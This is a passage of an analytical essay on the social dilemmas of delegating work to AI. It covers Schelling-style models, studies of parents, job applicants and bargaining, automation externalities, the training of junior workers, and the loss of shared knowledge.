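The town's total is 920 if everyone relies on humans and 900 if everyone delegates, but 80 people prefer delegation, so the human option would have lost a vote by 80 to 20. The complaint on the minority's behalf has to be that they lose a lot so that each of the others can gain a little, which is more contestable than Kahn's complaint. It also assumes that one person's points are comparable with another's. Schelling warns that this often isn't so, and that people's reactions to things like smells and noises can't be added together.

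If the points were money, the 20 could together pay each of the other 80 $1.10 to stay with humans. The 80 would each have $9.10 and the 20 would each have $9.60, so everyone would do better than under universal delegation. But anyone who took the money and delegated anyway would get $13 on top of it, so the deal would need enforcing.

When only the 20 hold back, the total is 904, slightly more than if everyone delegates. The 80 delegators get 9.8 each because they benefit from the human practitioners that the minority keeps in work. Their combined gain of 64 is larger than the minority's combined loss of 60. The few people who still pay for human work may therefore benefit their neighbours, but their own losses give them good reason to stop.

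The minority does badly because x is a share of the whole town. Suppose the minority had its own practitioners, whose quality and price depended only on how many of the 20 used them. If all 20 did, x would be 1 among them and they would get 14 each, as they did when the whole town relied on humans. The other 80 would get at least 9 each, so the total would be at least 1,000, more than under either of the town-wide arrangements. The community would be fairly stable. A member who delegated would get 13 instead of 14, assuming they still benefited from the others' practitioners. The group could lose three members without giving the rest a reason to go, but not four.

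Whether people can confine their reliance in this way depends on a distinction Schelling makes about k. Some goods depend on how many people cooperate, and others on how many don't. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to cover its cost, however many others use the light for free. But if enough crews hunt whales without limit, no group of restrained crews, however large, can save the stock.

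The translator's case is like the lighthouse case. If she needs six regular clients, six are enough, however many other firms the country has. Writing your own job applications may be more like the case of restrained whaling. If most applicants send out hundreds of AI-written letters, employers may stop reading letters, and an agreement among the people who still write their own can't prevent this.

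A larger population also helps where the number of people taking part matters more than their proportion. Schelling shows that the same pair of curves can produce a prisoner's dilemma in a small population and an assurance game in a large one, because the larger population has enough people to get past the tipping point. A city might therefore keep a human practice that a village would lose, even if city residents are no more attached to it than villagers are.

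### Two models of delegation from 2026

Two recent papers treat delegation to AI as a social dilemma, but they make different assumptions about what goes wrong.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats the choice of whether to check AI output as a prisoner's dilemma. A user can verify the output when it matters, or accept it by default and get more done. If the translator's clients all have their machine-translated contracts checked, they can all trust the contracts they receive. A client who skips the check saves the fee and still receives reliable contracts from the others, but if they all skip it, none of them can trust what they receive.

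Hila adds a second game about the norms a small group adopts, such as whether members disclose their use of AI and record where their material came from. This is an assurance game in the terms used here, because everyone is best off if all members follow these norms, but a member whose colleagues don't is better off not following them either.

Hila describes three possible outcomes of these games. In *delegation lock-in*, people who would prefer to verify give up because they fall behind those who don't. Researchers have begun to measure this pressure. In *stratified assurance*, a lasting minority keeps checking. In *high-integrity provenance*, institutions change the payoffs with rules, audits and penalties. Hila thinks lock-in may not last, because undetected errors could build up until nobody can tell good work from bad.

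The paper also has an equation for lock-in. When n people delegate, the value of delegating to each of them is P(n)/C + rn, where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is what a person gains from each additional user who works the same way. Quality falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them, but the gain from doing what everyone else does grows and can keep them delegating. This mechanism is plausible, but to know that people are trapped, we also need to know what verifying would be worth to one person acting alone and to everyone acting together. Hila gets this only from the payoff ranking that the prisoner's dilemma assumes. The model is conceptual and uses no data, so it is better evidence that lock-in could happen than that it will.

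In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) mathematically derive the outcomes of a "collaboration game". People meet in pairs to produce something, such as a report, and share the benefit equally. Each person can do their part themselves, have an AI do it, or do nothing. Doing the work themselves takes more effort than using AI. Over time, people copy whoever is doing better.

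The game's central assumption is *model collapse*, which happens when developers train new AI models on the output of earlier ones and the new models are worse. In the game, AI work is as good as human work when hardly anyone uses AI, and its quality falls as more people do.

In the game without AI, everyone works if the benefit is more than twice the cost, and otherwise nobody does. With AI, either everyone uses it, some use it while others do the work themselves, or some use it while others do nothing. AI makes people better off for tasks that nobody would have done without it, such as routine transcription. For tasks that people would have done themselves, whether AI makes them better off depends on how fast it gets worse with use.

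In one example from the paper, two partners who both do the work themselves each get a benefit of 4.5. Doing the work takes effort worth 2 per person, while using AI takes 1.5. Before AI, everyone works and gets a net 2.5. If AI's quality falls quickly with use (by 2 points between no use and universal use), the population settles at half human work and half AI, and everyone gets 2.25. Each AI user saves 0.5 in effort but loses 0.5 because the product is worse, so they have nothing to gain by changing. The worse product also takes 0.5 from their partner, which is an external cost.

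Baumann and colleagues prove that when human work and AI use settle into a stable mixture on a task that people would have done without AI, average welfare is always lower than if AI had never arrived. They conclude that such a mixture is a warning sign, although it may look like healthy cooperation between people and machines. If quality falls more slowly, everyone switches to AI, and they are better off only if the effort they save is worth more than the quality they lose. With the same costs and benefits, a fall of 0.4 leaves each person 0.1 better off, and a fall of 0.7 leaves them 0.2 worse off. In the second case, as in the town with a = 5, everyone delegates but would prefer that nobody did.

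The result depends heavily on model collapse, without which AI never reduces welfare in this game. Baumann and colleagues note that AI-generated text is already common in Wikipedia, news articles and scientific papers, but AI models have kept improving, so severe collapse isn't a safe general forecast. However, the proof doesn't depend on why AI work gets worse as more people use it, so the same conclusion would follow if the cause were a shortage of people able to correct AI's mistakes.

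Baumann and colleagues also examine habit by supposing that people divide their time between "busy-work", where AI helps, and "poetry", where it does harm, and use the same approach for both. In one of their examples, when people spend all their time on poetry, 40% of them use AI and the average loss is 0.12. When they spend about 56% of their time on busy-work, everyone uses AI for both and the loss rises to 0.75. It is extreme to assume that people never switch approaches, but the pattern is similar when switching carries a small penalty. Individual settings could help with this part of the problem, since a person could allow AI for busy-work and block it for poetry.

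Only Hila's model has lock-in in the sense that the outcome depends on where people start. In the collaboration game, each combination of costs, benefits and model collapse leads to one stable outcome, whatever the starting point. People keep using AI because each of them is still better off doing so, and they would return to human work if that changed. The town can have either problem, depending on a. At a = 3, people may be stuck with delegation only because they have already left their practitioners, while at a = 5 they would delegate whatever their history.

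Neither model includes the good that matters most to the translator. In the collaboration game, human work is only a burden, so when AI replaces all of it without any loss of quality, the model records an improvement equal to the effort saved. Nobody in the game enjoys the work or wants other people to rely on them. Hila includes users who want to understand things for themselves, but the shared loss Hila describes is a loss of reliable knowledge. Both papers give reasons to think that separate choices to delegate can make the delegators themselves worse off, but they don't show how bad it is for someone to lose a role when the delegators do well.

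### Gradual decline, unequal people and easy return

In the town with identical people, everyone stays until a passes 4 and then everyone leaves. Few roles end that suddenly. When reliance on humans declines slowly, with no tipping point, some people may still be losing something because of others' choices, even though it can look as if people are just changing their minds one at a time.

Schelling's method for people whose payoffs differ can test this. For each possible share of people choosing Right, it calculates the share who would then prefer Right, and the population settles where the two are equal. Suppose the townspeople's extra attachment to human practitioners is spread evenly from 0 to 12 points, and the other payoffs stay the same. Reliance on humans then declines gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. Everyone relies on humans at a = 4, five sixths do at a = 5, one sixth do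 at a = 9, and nobody does at a = 10.

But people still affect one another. At a = 9, ten out of every twelve people have left. Five would have left even if everyone else had stayed, and the other five left only because others had left before them. A researcher who saw the steady fall in numbers, without knowing why each person left, could easily mistake all of it for a change in taste.

Whether the decline is gradual or sudden depends on how much people differ. In this example, the decline is gradual if their attachments span more than 6 points, because 6 is the difference between what the two groups gain as x goes from 0 to 1. If the attachments spanned only 3 points, everyone would leave soon after a passed 4, as in the town where everyone was alike. The argument therefore doesn't require a tipping point, though a tipping point makes the loss harder to foresee and reverse.

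Decline can also stop partway. Suppose delegators gain more from human practitioners than the practitioners' own clients do, perhaps because AI systems learn from the work that those clients pay for. If x is the share of people who rely on humans, let relying on a human be worth 5 + 4x and delegating be worth 3 + 10x. The town then settles with a third of its people relying on humans, because if fewer do, some delegators gain by switching back. Everyone gets about 6.3, compared with 9 if they all relied on humans, so separate choices still leave them worse off. But the role survives, with roughly a third as many practitioners.

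Easy return weakens the argument more. Suppose a client could find a good human translator at short notice even if nobody else was using one, so that the payoff from relying on a human was 4 + 4x instead of −2 + 10x. At a = 3, relying on a human would always have a higher payoff than delegating, which would remove the assurance problem because nobody could get stuck delegating. At a = 5, the prisoner's dilemma would remain, because delegating would still always have the higher payoff, by 1 point, and everyone would still end up with 5 instead of 8. But the minimum viable coalition would fall from 70% to 25%, so a much smaller group could gain by jointly refusing to delegate.

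A railway that could lay on a train at a day's notice would also have solved Kahn's problem, because Ithaca wouldn't have needed one running all year in case of snow. In reality, *No, an Amtrak Station in Ithaca Is Not an Absurd Idea* (Lam, 2018) was still making the case for a passenger service 57 years after the last train. New Jersey's state transit agency and New York State would both have to restore track, and Amtrak, the national passenger operator, would have to get access to it. The train would have to make the trip from the New York City area in under four hours to compete with a bus that took five or six.

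A translator is much easier to bring back than a railway, at least for a while. If she left for a job in logistics two years ago, she could be translating again within a week of her old clients calling. After twenty years she may have retired, and the clients would need to find someone who had learned to translate while hardly anybody was paying for it.

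## Delegating because others do

Well before she loses her last client, the translator may find it hard to keep refusing to use AI. Suppose three other Portuguese translators in her city start drafting with it and offer next-day delivery at two thirds of her price. Her work is as good as it was, but she now loses contracts because she doesn't use AI, so she may start using it to keep the clients she has.

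She is under *pressure to delegate*, meaning that other people's use of AI leaves her worse off if she declines to use it. The people in the worked example were under the same pressure, because relying on a human became a worse option for each of them as others delegated.

Other people's use of AI can also lead someone to delegate without any pressure. The translator might learn from colleagues she respects, seeing them do good work with AI and concluding that it is better than she thought. Or she might imitate them, taking it up just because everyone around her has. Pressure, unlike learning and imitation, does not depend on her knowing what her colleagues are doing, since she would lose contracts to them even if she never found out. If they all gave up AI tomorrow, she would keep using it if she had learned that it was good, but she would stop if she had only been keeping up.

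Companies and economists often treat what people choose as evidence of what they want. If the translator buys an AI subscription under pressure, we can infer that she prefers using AI to being one of the few translators who don't, but not that she prefers this market to one where no translator uses it. Similarly, the Ithaca railway couldn't tell from its ticket sales what the line was worth to residents. To learn which market people prefer, we have to ask them what they would choose for themselves and, separately, for everyone.

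### What parents bid for AI

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents both questions. Their two main experiments involved 1,992 parents of teenagers aged 13 to 18, recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Each parent stated the most they would pay for their teenager to have a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI model, which cost $60 in total.

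One parent in every hundred would win a prize. If the winner's bid was higher than a random sum of money, they would get the subscription. Otherwise, they would get the money. This gives parents a reason to bid what the subscription is worth to them. A parent who values it at $25 but bids $40 might end up with the subscription when they could have had $35 in cash.

Each parent made four bids, one each for the cases in which 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers told them that only the bid for the case closest to the true percentage would count. In the first experiment, with 993 American parents, bids rose from about $17 at 20% peer use to about $28 at 80%, or $1.83 for every 10 percentage points.

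All the parents in this experiment read that AI improves students' writing and language work while they use it. About half, chosen at random, also read a warning about a field experiment in which high school students who had used GPT scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when later tested without it. The warning changed parents' beliefs. When they guessed the result of another study, parents who had read the warning expected AI to harm students' thinking on average, while the rest still expected a benefit. But their bids were only 36 cents lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

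The researchers also asked parents whether they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI and that students learn as they had before. Of the parents who had not read the warning, 44% said yes, compared with 57% of those who had. But the warning did not change how much parents would pay for their own child to have AI.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a rat race. In their model, it occurs when a parent buys AI but would rather it didn't exist. Let S be the short-run advantage that AI gives a child, L the long-run harm to the child's skills and p the price, all measured by how much they matter to the parent. The parent buys AI if S is at least L + p. Let F be how much a child without AI falls behind because others use it, and H what the child loses because other students' skills decline. The parent would rather AI didn't exist if S is no more than L + p + F + H.

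For example, if S is $50 and L and p are $20 each, the parent buys the subscription and is $10 better off than if they had refused it. If F is $25 and H is zero, they are $15 worse off than if nobody had AI. If F is instead $5, they still buy the subscription but are $5 better off than if nobody had AI, so there is no rat race.

In the first experiment, 458 of the 993 parents had a teenager who used AI but said they would prefer that no student could use it. When the researchers asked them to explain, the most common answer, from 20%, was about not falling behind, such as "We let him use AI so he can keep up with his peers." The researchers treat this as a lower bound, because written answers are a noisy measure of people's motives. But some of the 458 weren't responding to competition. About 13% allowed AI only outside schoolwork, and another 13% only in limited ways. A parent who lets her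 daughter use AI for a résumé but not for an essay can consistently want AI out of schools.

The second experiment also casts doubt on the finding that the warning didn't affect bids. It involved 999 parents from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, none of whom read about AI's short-run benefits. The warning cut their bids by $4.22, or almost a fifth, and made the bids about a third less sensitive to peer use. Parents seem to respond to evidence of harm, at least when they haven't just read about the benefits.

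### Separating pressure from learning

Parents who hear that 80% of teenagers use AI might bid more because they conclude that AI is good. If so, the same news should make them less keen to ban it. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in two further experiments.

In one study, 200 parents imagined that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI. Support for a ban was about 2 percentage points higher in the 80% group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other study, 674 parents read that surveys had found that about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Both figures were true of some of the researchers' survey samples. Reading the higher figure didn't significantly raise parents' ratings of the AI product or of the importance of AI literacy, or significantly change their support for a ban. If anything, parents who read it put more weight on critical thinking,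 a skill they might expect AI to erode.

These results suggest that learning isn't the main explanation, but they don't rule out a modest amount of it. The second test changed parents' estimates of peer use by only 15 points. At the rate found in the first experiment, that would have raised bids by less than $3, and the learning behind such a small change would be hard to detect. Neither test measured bids, so comparing their results with the bids also means comparing different groups of parents.

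Imitation is harder to rule out. A parent who just wants their child to have what other children have would bid more as use spread, even if their opinions of AI and of a ban stayed the same. The best evidence against this explanation is that most of the 200 parents agreed that a child without AI would be at a disadvantage, which gives them a reason to want AI for their child beyond fitting in.

Most of these parents also said they would be unlikely to let their child use AI if nobody else in the class did. That answer fits an assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma to which Bursztyn and colleagues compare the situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, the parents would want AI for their child even if no other child had it. If they meant what they said, a class that had given up AI together might need little policing, though it is easy to promise restraint in a situation that is unlikely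 to arise.

There are other reasons to be careful about applying these results widely. Only half of the people who reached the comprehension question about the bidding got it right, and the rest couldn't continue. Nearly all the teenagers in the first experiment already used AI, so the bids measure demand for a better version rather than the decision to start. In all but one of the regions the researchers observed, more than 70% of teenagers used AI, so the 80% bid was almost always the one that counted. The parents didn't know this and thought all four cases were quite likely. They could also state a preference for a world without student AI without giving anything up. In a real vote, they would have had to consider who would enforce the rule and which uses it would cover.

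The researchers suggest that firms and countries adopting AI face similar pressure. That is plausible, but parents' worries about a child's grades are weak evidence for it. An adult deciding how to do their own job knows more about the work and might enjoy it.

### When anyone can write a good cover letter

A teenager who declines to use AI will still learn algebra, whatever other students do, but declining it in job applications can achieve much less than it used to when other people use it.

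Employers have traditionally learned something from a good cover letter because it takes effort to write. Economists call this a *signal*, an action that reveals a hidden quality because people who have the quality find the action easier or more worthwhile. A programmer who understands a job can quickly write something specific about it, while one who doesn't has to work harder or send something generic. If anyone can produce a specific letter in seconds, employers can no longer use it to tell the two programmers apart.

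In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform added its own button for generating proposals. Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how well they engaged with the particular job, and used click records to estimate how long each took to write.

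Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting their price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. In the 2024 data, the equivalent price cut was $14.85. Employers had good reason to give proposals less weight. In the earlier period, a worker's proposals were better tailored when they spent longer on them, and better-tailored proposals predicted five-star work. Later, proposals from the platform's AI tool scored more than twice the old average, but the ones that took longer scored lower, and the scores no longer predicted how well the job would go.

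These proposals mattered even though they had taken only about a minute and a half to write on average. Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

To estimate who loses when letters carry no information, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated it without written signals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they did badly when they had to compete on price. Wages fell by 5% and workers' overall gains by 4%, but employers gained very slightly because lower wages made up for hiring less able workers. If this is right, employers have little reason to bring the old letters back.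 However, these effects were simulated rather than observed in the market, and the simulation removes the signal completely while holding everything else fixed.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform in the months after the AI button appeared. They measured tailoring more simply, by the words a letter shared with the job post. The link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52% overall, by about 70% for letters written with the tool and about 36% for letters written without it. Some of the 36% fall may have come from applicants using ChatGPT, which the researchers couldn't observe. But employers couldn't see who had used AI either, so applicants who had written every word themselves probably lost out too.

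Overall hiring and wages didn't noticeably change, but employers relied more on applicants' past work and reviews. The link between these and getting a reply grew by 22%. This may have kept hiring steady, but it favours people who already have a record. An unusually thoughtful letter will now do less to help a new translator with no reviews stand out than it once did.

The pressure to delegate is unusual here because people who write their own letters have lost more than AI users have clearly gained. Cui and colleagues estimate that access to the tool raised an applicant's chance of a reply by about 5%, but they call this only suggestive because it didn't hold up under further checks.

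Other research suggests the problem extends beyond one platform. In experiments reported by Columbia Business School, generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less-qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on high-quality letters that people had written themselves. This may help people who write well, but only if recruiters can recognise those letters.

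### When delegating helps other people

Delegation can also leave other people better off. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran a bargaining experiment with 243 people in groups of three. Each player had coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. They took turns offering a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two could accept or refuse it.

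Each person played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each. An Advisor suggested a move that the player could change, a Coach commented on the player's plan, and a Delegate made a move that the player could not veto. All three used the same AI model. Players could take any turn without the help, and they could not see whether others were using it.

In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved about 54% of the largest possible gain from trade. Groups with access to the Delegate achieved about 8 percentage points more, while the Advisor and the Coach made no detectable difference. On their own, people tended to offer small, even swaps. The AI offered larger trades that created more value, but players with an Advisor changed 29% of the offers they requested from it, more often making them smaller than larger.

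People who made all their own offers also did well in the Delegate games. They gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier experiment, and slightly more than the people who used the Delegate. If the Delegate caused this, it was improving the market for everyone, and people were using it less than was best for the group. They used it for just under half of their offers. When asked which kind of help they would want in future, 44% chose the Advisor and only 19% the Delegate.

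The evidence for this benefit is fairly weak. Neither the group gain nor the gain to non-users is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The people who chose to play without the Delegate may also have been better bargainers. Zhu and colleagues point out that Advisor games had about as many good AI trades, yet people who made their own offers in those games gained nothing. It may also have helped that the other players didn't know when an offer came from a machine, since knowing might have made them warier.

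The judgment "too little" is also based only on chips. One player who preferred the Advisor liked having "full control", which is a reason to accept a lower score. Zhu and colleagues add that small, even swaps can build trust, which matters more between people who will deal with each other again than in a nine-turn game.

Even so, the experiment helps explain when delegation benefits others. In the chip game, a player can gain only by offering something that another player accepts, and a better offer can make both richer. When two people apply for one job, whatever helps one hurts the other's chances. Delegation is therefore more likely to help others when it creates something they can share, and to harm them when it mainly moves the user up a ranking. Galdin and Silbert make a similar distinction about writing. AI can damage communication when people write to persuade, because the effort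 was part of the message, but can improve it when they write to inform. An employer who uses AI to describe a job more clearly may save everyone time.

Other people's use of AI puts pressure on a person to join in when it increases what that person gains by joining, whether it helps or harms them overall. In the chip game, people who held out did at least as well as those who delegated, so any benefit they got from others' delegation came without pressure to delegate. In Baumann and colleagues' collaboration game, more AI use made AI worse, which harmed everyone but gave the remaining human workers less reason to switch. Parents face both harm and pressure if they are right that a child without AI falls behind as others adopt it.

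One person's delegation can also help some people and harm others. A company that has AI write to its Portuguese suppliers may send them clearer letters and buy more from them. Both sides gain, and either can refuse a deal it doesn't like, but the translator who used to write the letters loses work and has no say in those deals.

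## How delegation removes customers, training and shared knowledge in markets and professions

A translator whose clients switch to AI can see why her work has gone. Delegation also takes work from people in less visible ways. A piano teacher whose pupils don't want to learn from a machine will still lose them if employers replace their parents with AI and the families can't afford lessons. A graduate may want to become a translator when agencies no longer offer the simple work on which their older staff learned. A translator who still has clients and skill may find that her colleagues have stopped sharing what they know.

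### Customers who have lost their pay

A firm that replaces workers with AI saves their wages, but those workers used to spend part of their wages at other firms. In a 2026 economic model, the lost spending could leave every firm in a sector worse off, as well as the sector's workers. The example below uses the model's formulas with made-up numbers.

Suppose ten firms compete in a sector. A task costs $100 if a worker does it and $60 if AI does, so automating it saves the firm $40. The worker loses $100 in pay, recovers $40 through other work or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $60 on what the sector sells, so each automated task costs the sector $30 in sales. The ten firms split sales equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only $3. Its nine rivals lose the other $27, which is an external cost.

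In this example, the cost of converting a task to AI rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $50 for the hardest. Each firm stops at 74 tasks, when converting the next one would cost $37, which is the $40 it saves minus the $3 it loses in sales. If the ten firms decided together, they would count all $30 of lost sales and stop at 20 tasks, when conversion cost $10. In general, firms acting separately automate a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of their tasks, where s is the saving per task, ℓ is the sales the whole sector loses per task, N is the number of firms and k is the cost of converting the hardest task. Acting together, they would automate (s − ℓ)/k.

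When each firm automates 20 tasks, it earns $100 more than if none had automated, and its workers lose $1,200 in income. When each automates 74, it earns about $630 less than if none had automated, and its workers lose $4,440. But a firm that refused to automate while its rivals went ahead would earn about $2,000 less, because it would lose almost as many sales as they do and save nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and no firm can escape it just by understanding it.

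More competition makes the problem worse because it spreads the lost sales over more rivals. With the same numbers, a single firm would automate 20 of its 100 tasks, each of two firms would automate 50, and each of a hundred firms would automate 79. More productive AI also widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly. Each firm hopes to use it to take customers from the others, but they all expand at once and none gains any. However, more productive AI also makes goods cheaper. The model counts money rather than what the money buys, an acknowledged limitation, so people may be better off than their incomes suggest.

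The same economists compared several remedies. A basic income gives people more to spend whether or not firms automate, so it raises sales without changing what a firm gains by automating one more task. A tax on profits doesn't change this either, because a firm that keeps 70% of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. Profit-sharing helps a little, since workers spend some of what they receive in the sector, but in the example even handing over all the profits would only reduce automation from 74 tasks per firm to 69. If five of the ten firms kept to an agreement, each would automate 50 tasks while the other five carried on at 74, and the firms would find it hard to check how much the others were automating. In the model, only a tax on each automated task removes the whole problem. A tax of $27 per task makes each firm pay for the sales its rivals lose, and it brings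 every firm down to 20 automated tasks.

The model has no central bank, though, and adding one changes the answer. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) starts from the same external cost. Automation moves income from workers, who spend all of it, to owners, who save much of theirs, and the fall in spending can cause a slump even as productivity rises. But if the central bank keeps interest rates low enough for full employment, the same automation produces a boom. Workers eventually consume more, because output grows by more than their share of it shrinks. This may be difficult for the central bank, since the policy raises inflation at first and interest rates may later reach their lower limit. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend also subsidising employment or cutting labour taxes. Their model treats the amount of automation as fixed by technology, so it can't show whether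 firms automate too much, but it gives good reason to doubt that a tax on automation is the only way to replace the lost spending.

The case for the tax also depends on how much income displaced workers recover, which was 40% in the example. At 90%, firms acting together would automate 70 tasks and firms acting separately would automate 79, so the excess would be small. At 100%, the two figures would be the same. If displaced workers moved into jobs paying 120% of their old wages, firms would automate too little, because each would ignore the extra customers it created for the others.

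The economists expect recovery to fall short because workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. But that evidence covers only the people who lost jobs, and total spending also depends on what new kinds of work pay everyone else. The speed of displacement matters too, because people need time to retrain. The economists accept that the harm they describe would require more and faster displacement than has happened so far. A sign of that harm would be profits falling during mass layoffs, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits.

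The model measures only income and spending. If a government paid displaced workers their full former wages to do nothing, the external cost would disappear and the firms would be right to automate 80 tasks out of 100, but a translator on full pay would still have nobody relying on her. The model is more relevant to the piano teacher, whose customers still want her but have less to spend. She will probably teach fewer pupils and charge them less. She loses the role only if too few pupils remain to cover her studio rent.

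### Learning from junior work

The translator learned her trade by translating birth certificates and delivery notes while an older colleague corrected her mistakes. Many professions train people this way. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of senior lawyers, who advise clients only after years of reviewing contracts and researching precedents. If a firm leaves this work to AI, its contracts still get reviewed, but its junior lawyers no longer gain the experience they need to become senior ones.

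An employer that will need senior staff later may still have little reason to train them, because their skills are useful throughout the industry. Suppose a translation agency gives a junior translator simple documents for three years, when AI could do them for less. Every other agency in the city would then like to hire her, and her employer has to pay her what they would, so it gets little back from training her. If all the agencies reason like this, they may all struggle in fifteen years to find anyone who can handle a difficult contract.

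Novices gain from training, so they could pay for it by accepting lower wages. Economists disagree about how far this solves the problem. As Afrouzi and colleagues describe it, Garicano and Rayo's 2025 model of apprenticeship has no external cost. In that model, training survives AI if the expert and the novice together gain more from it than it costs to take the novice on. AI raises what a novice can earn without training, which makes apprenticeships harder to sustain, but it also makes trained experts more productive. In Ide's model, also from 2025, novices have too little money to pay for their training and employers can't lower wages below a certain point, so firms automate more junior work than is good for society.

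Another obstacle, according to Afrouzi and colleagues, is that each firm employs many people, so one junior's pay cut is too small to affect which tasks it automates. Many workers and firms would have to act together. The harm is a price effect because it works through the wages people can expect later in their careers. Whether such effects give anyone a claim is a separate question.

In one model, people start as workers, learn faster the more tasks workers still do, and become managers once they have enough skill. AI can do the workers' tasks, which leaves them less to learn from, or help managers create new tasks, which gives workers more to learn from. If people can learn a lot on the job, the same economy can settle in either of two states. In one, firms automate little, and workers earn less but learn quickly and become the managers who create tasks for the next workers. In the other,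 firms automate most or all of the workers' tasks, and people learn little or nothing.

Cheaper AI increases learning in the first state and reduces it in the second. People are better off overall in the first, but firms' profits are about the same in both, so a firm would struggle to tell from its accounts that the economy was in the worse state. A general tax on AI could backfire by discouraging managers from creating new work. Afrouzi and colleagues would instead tax the profits from automating tasks and subsidise spending on new tasks at the same rate.

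This account is weakest where it assumes that people learn only from tasks their employers need them to do. An agency could ask juniors to translate documents that AI has already translated, then compare the two versions. The agency would be paying wages for work it couldn't sell, but people already pay for years of university without producing anything to sell. AI could also teach juniors, although using it at work doesn't guarantee that they learn. Afrouzi and colleagues cite a 2026 randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which found that using AI reduced how much people learned of the skills they would need to advance. A junior who does get a job may therefore learn less in it than her predecessors did.

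### Hiring of young workers

If firms are giving junior work to AI, we would expect them to hire fewer young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. It finds no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

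Roughly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The research summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that young people's employment grew by about 10% in those occupations after November 2022 and fell by about 11% in the more exposed ones. The gap had been 15% a year earlier.

Several details fit the training argument. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more to support their own work. Young people have lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in those that depend on knowledge from practice and mentoring, which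 juniors miss if they are never hired.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or adjust for rising interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Part of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring are in the same direction but depend more on the method.

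The pattern is similar in France. In *Generative AI*, a French central bank post from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs.

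These hiring figures may exaggerate the loss of places. Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer contracts were ending, and when fewer people leave their jobs, employers have fewer vacancies to fill. This still hurts young people looking for a first job, but AI may not be doing the work they would have been hired to do. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment. It adds that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons.

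The clearest case is computer programming, where INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, notes that employment has fallen over two years in both France and the United States while the value the sector produces has been rising. A shortage of customers can't easily explain this. For other professions, there is good evidence that young people are having more trouble getting in, but much weaker evidence about how much of that is due to AI. It is also too early to know whether hiring fewer beginners will lead to a shortage of experts, since people who would have started in 2023 would still be fairly junior.

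### Private answers and public knowledge

Even fully trained practitioners depend on what others in the profession know. Suppose a translator spends an afternoon working out how to put a term from Portuguese inheritance law into English, then posts the answer on a translators' forum, where it saves others the same work. If she asks an AI instead, her client may get an equally good translation, but she posts nothing for other translators to use.

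*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) builds a model around this difference. In the model, each person needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of their own situation, such as a particular patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the situation is useless without the general knowledge to interpret it. When people make an effort to learn, they find out about their own situation and, as a by-product, add a little to what everyone knows. They make all the effort themselves, but other people get nearly all the benefit of the by-product.

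In the basic model, AI gives advice only about a person's own situation. The advice replaces the part of the effort that people had a private reason to make, so they make less effort, and the community loses the shared knowledge that effort would have produced as a by-product. Each person still makes better decisions with the advice than without it, given what the community knows at the time.

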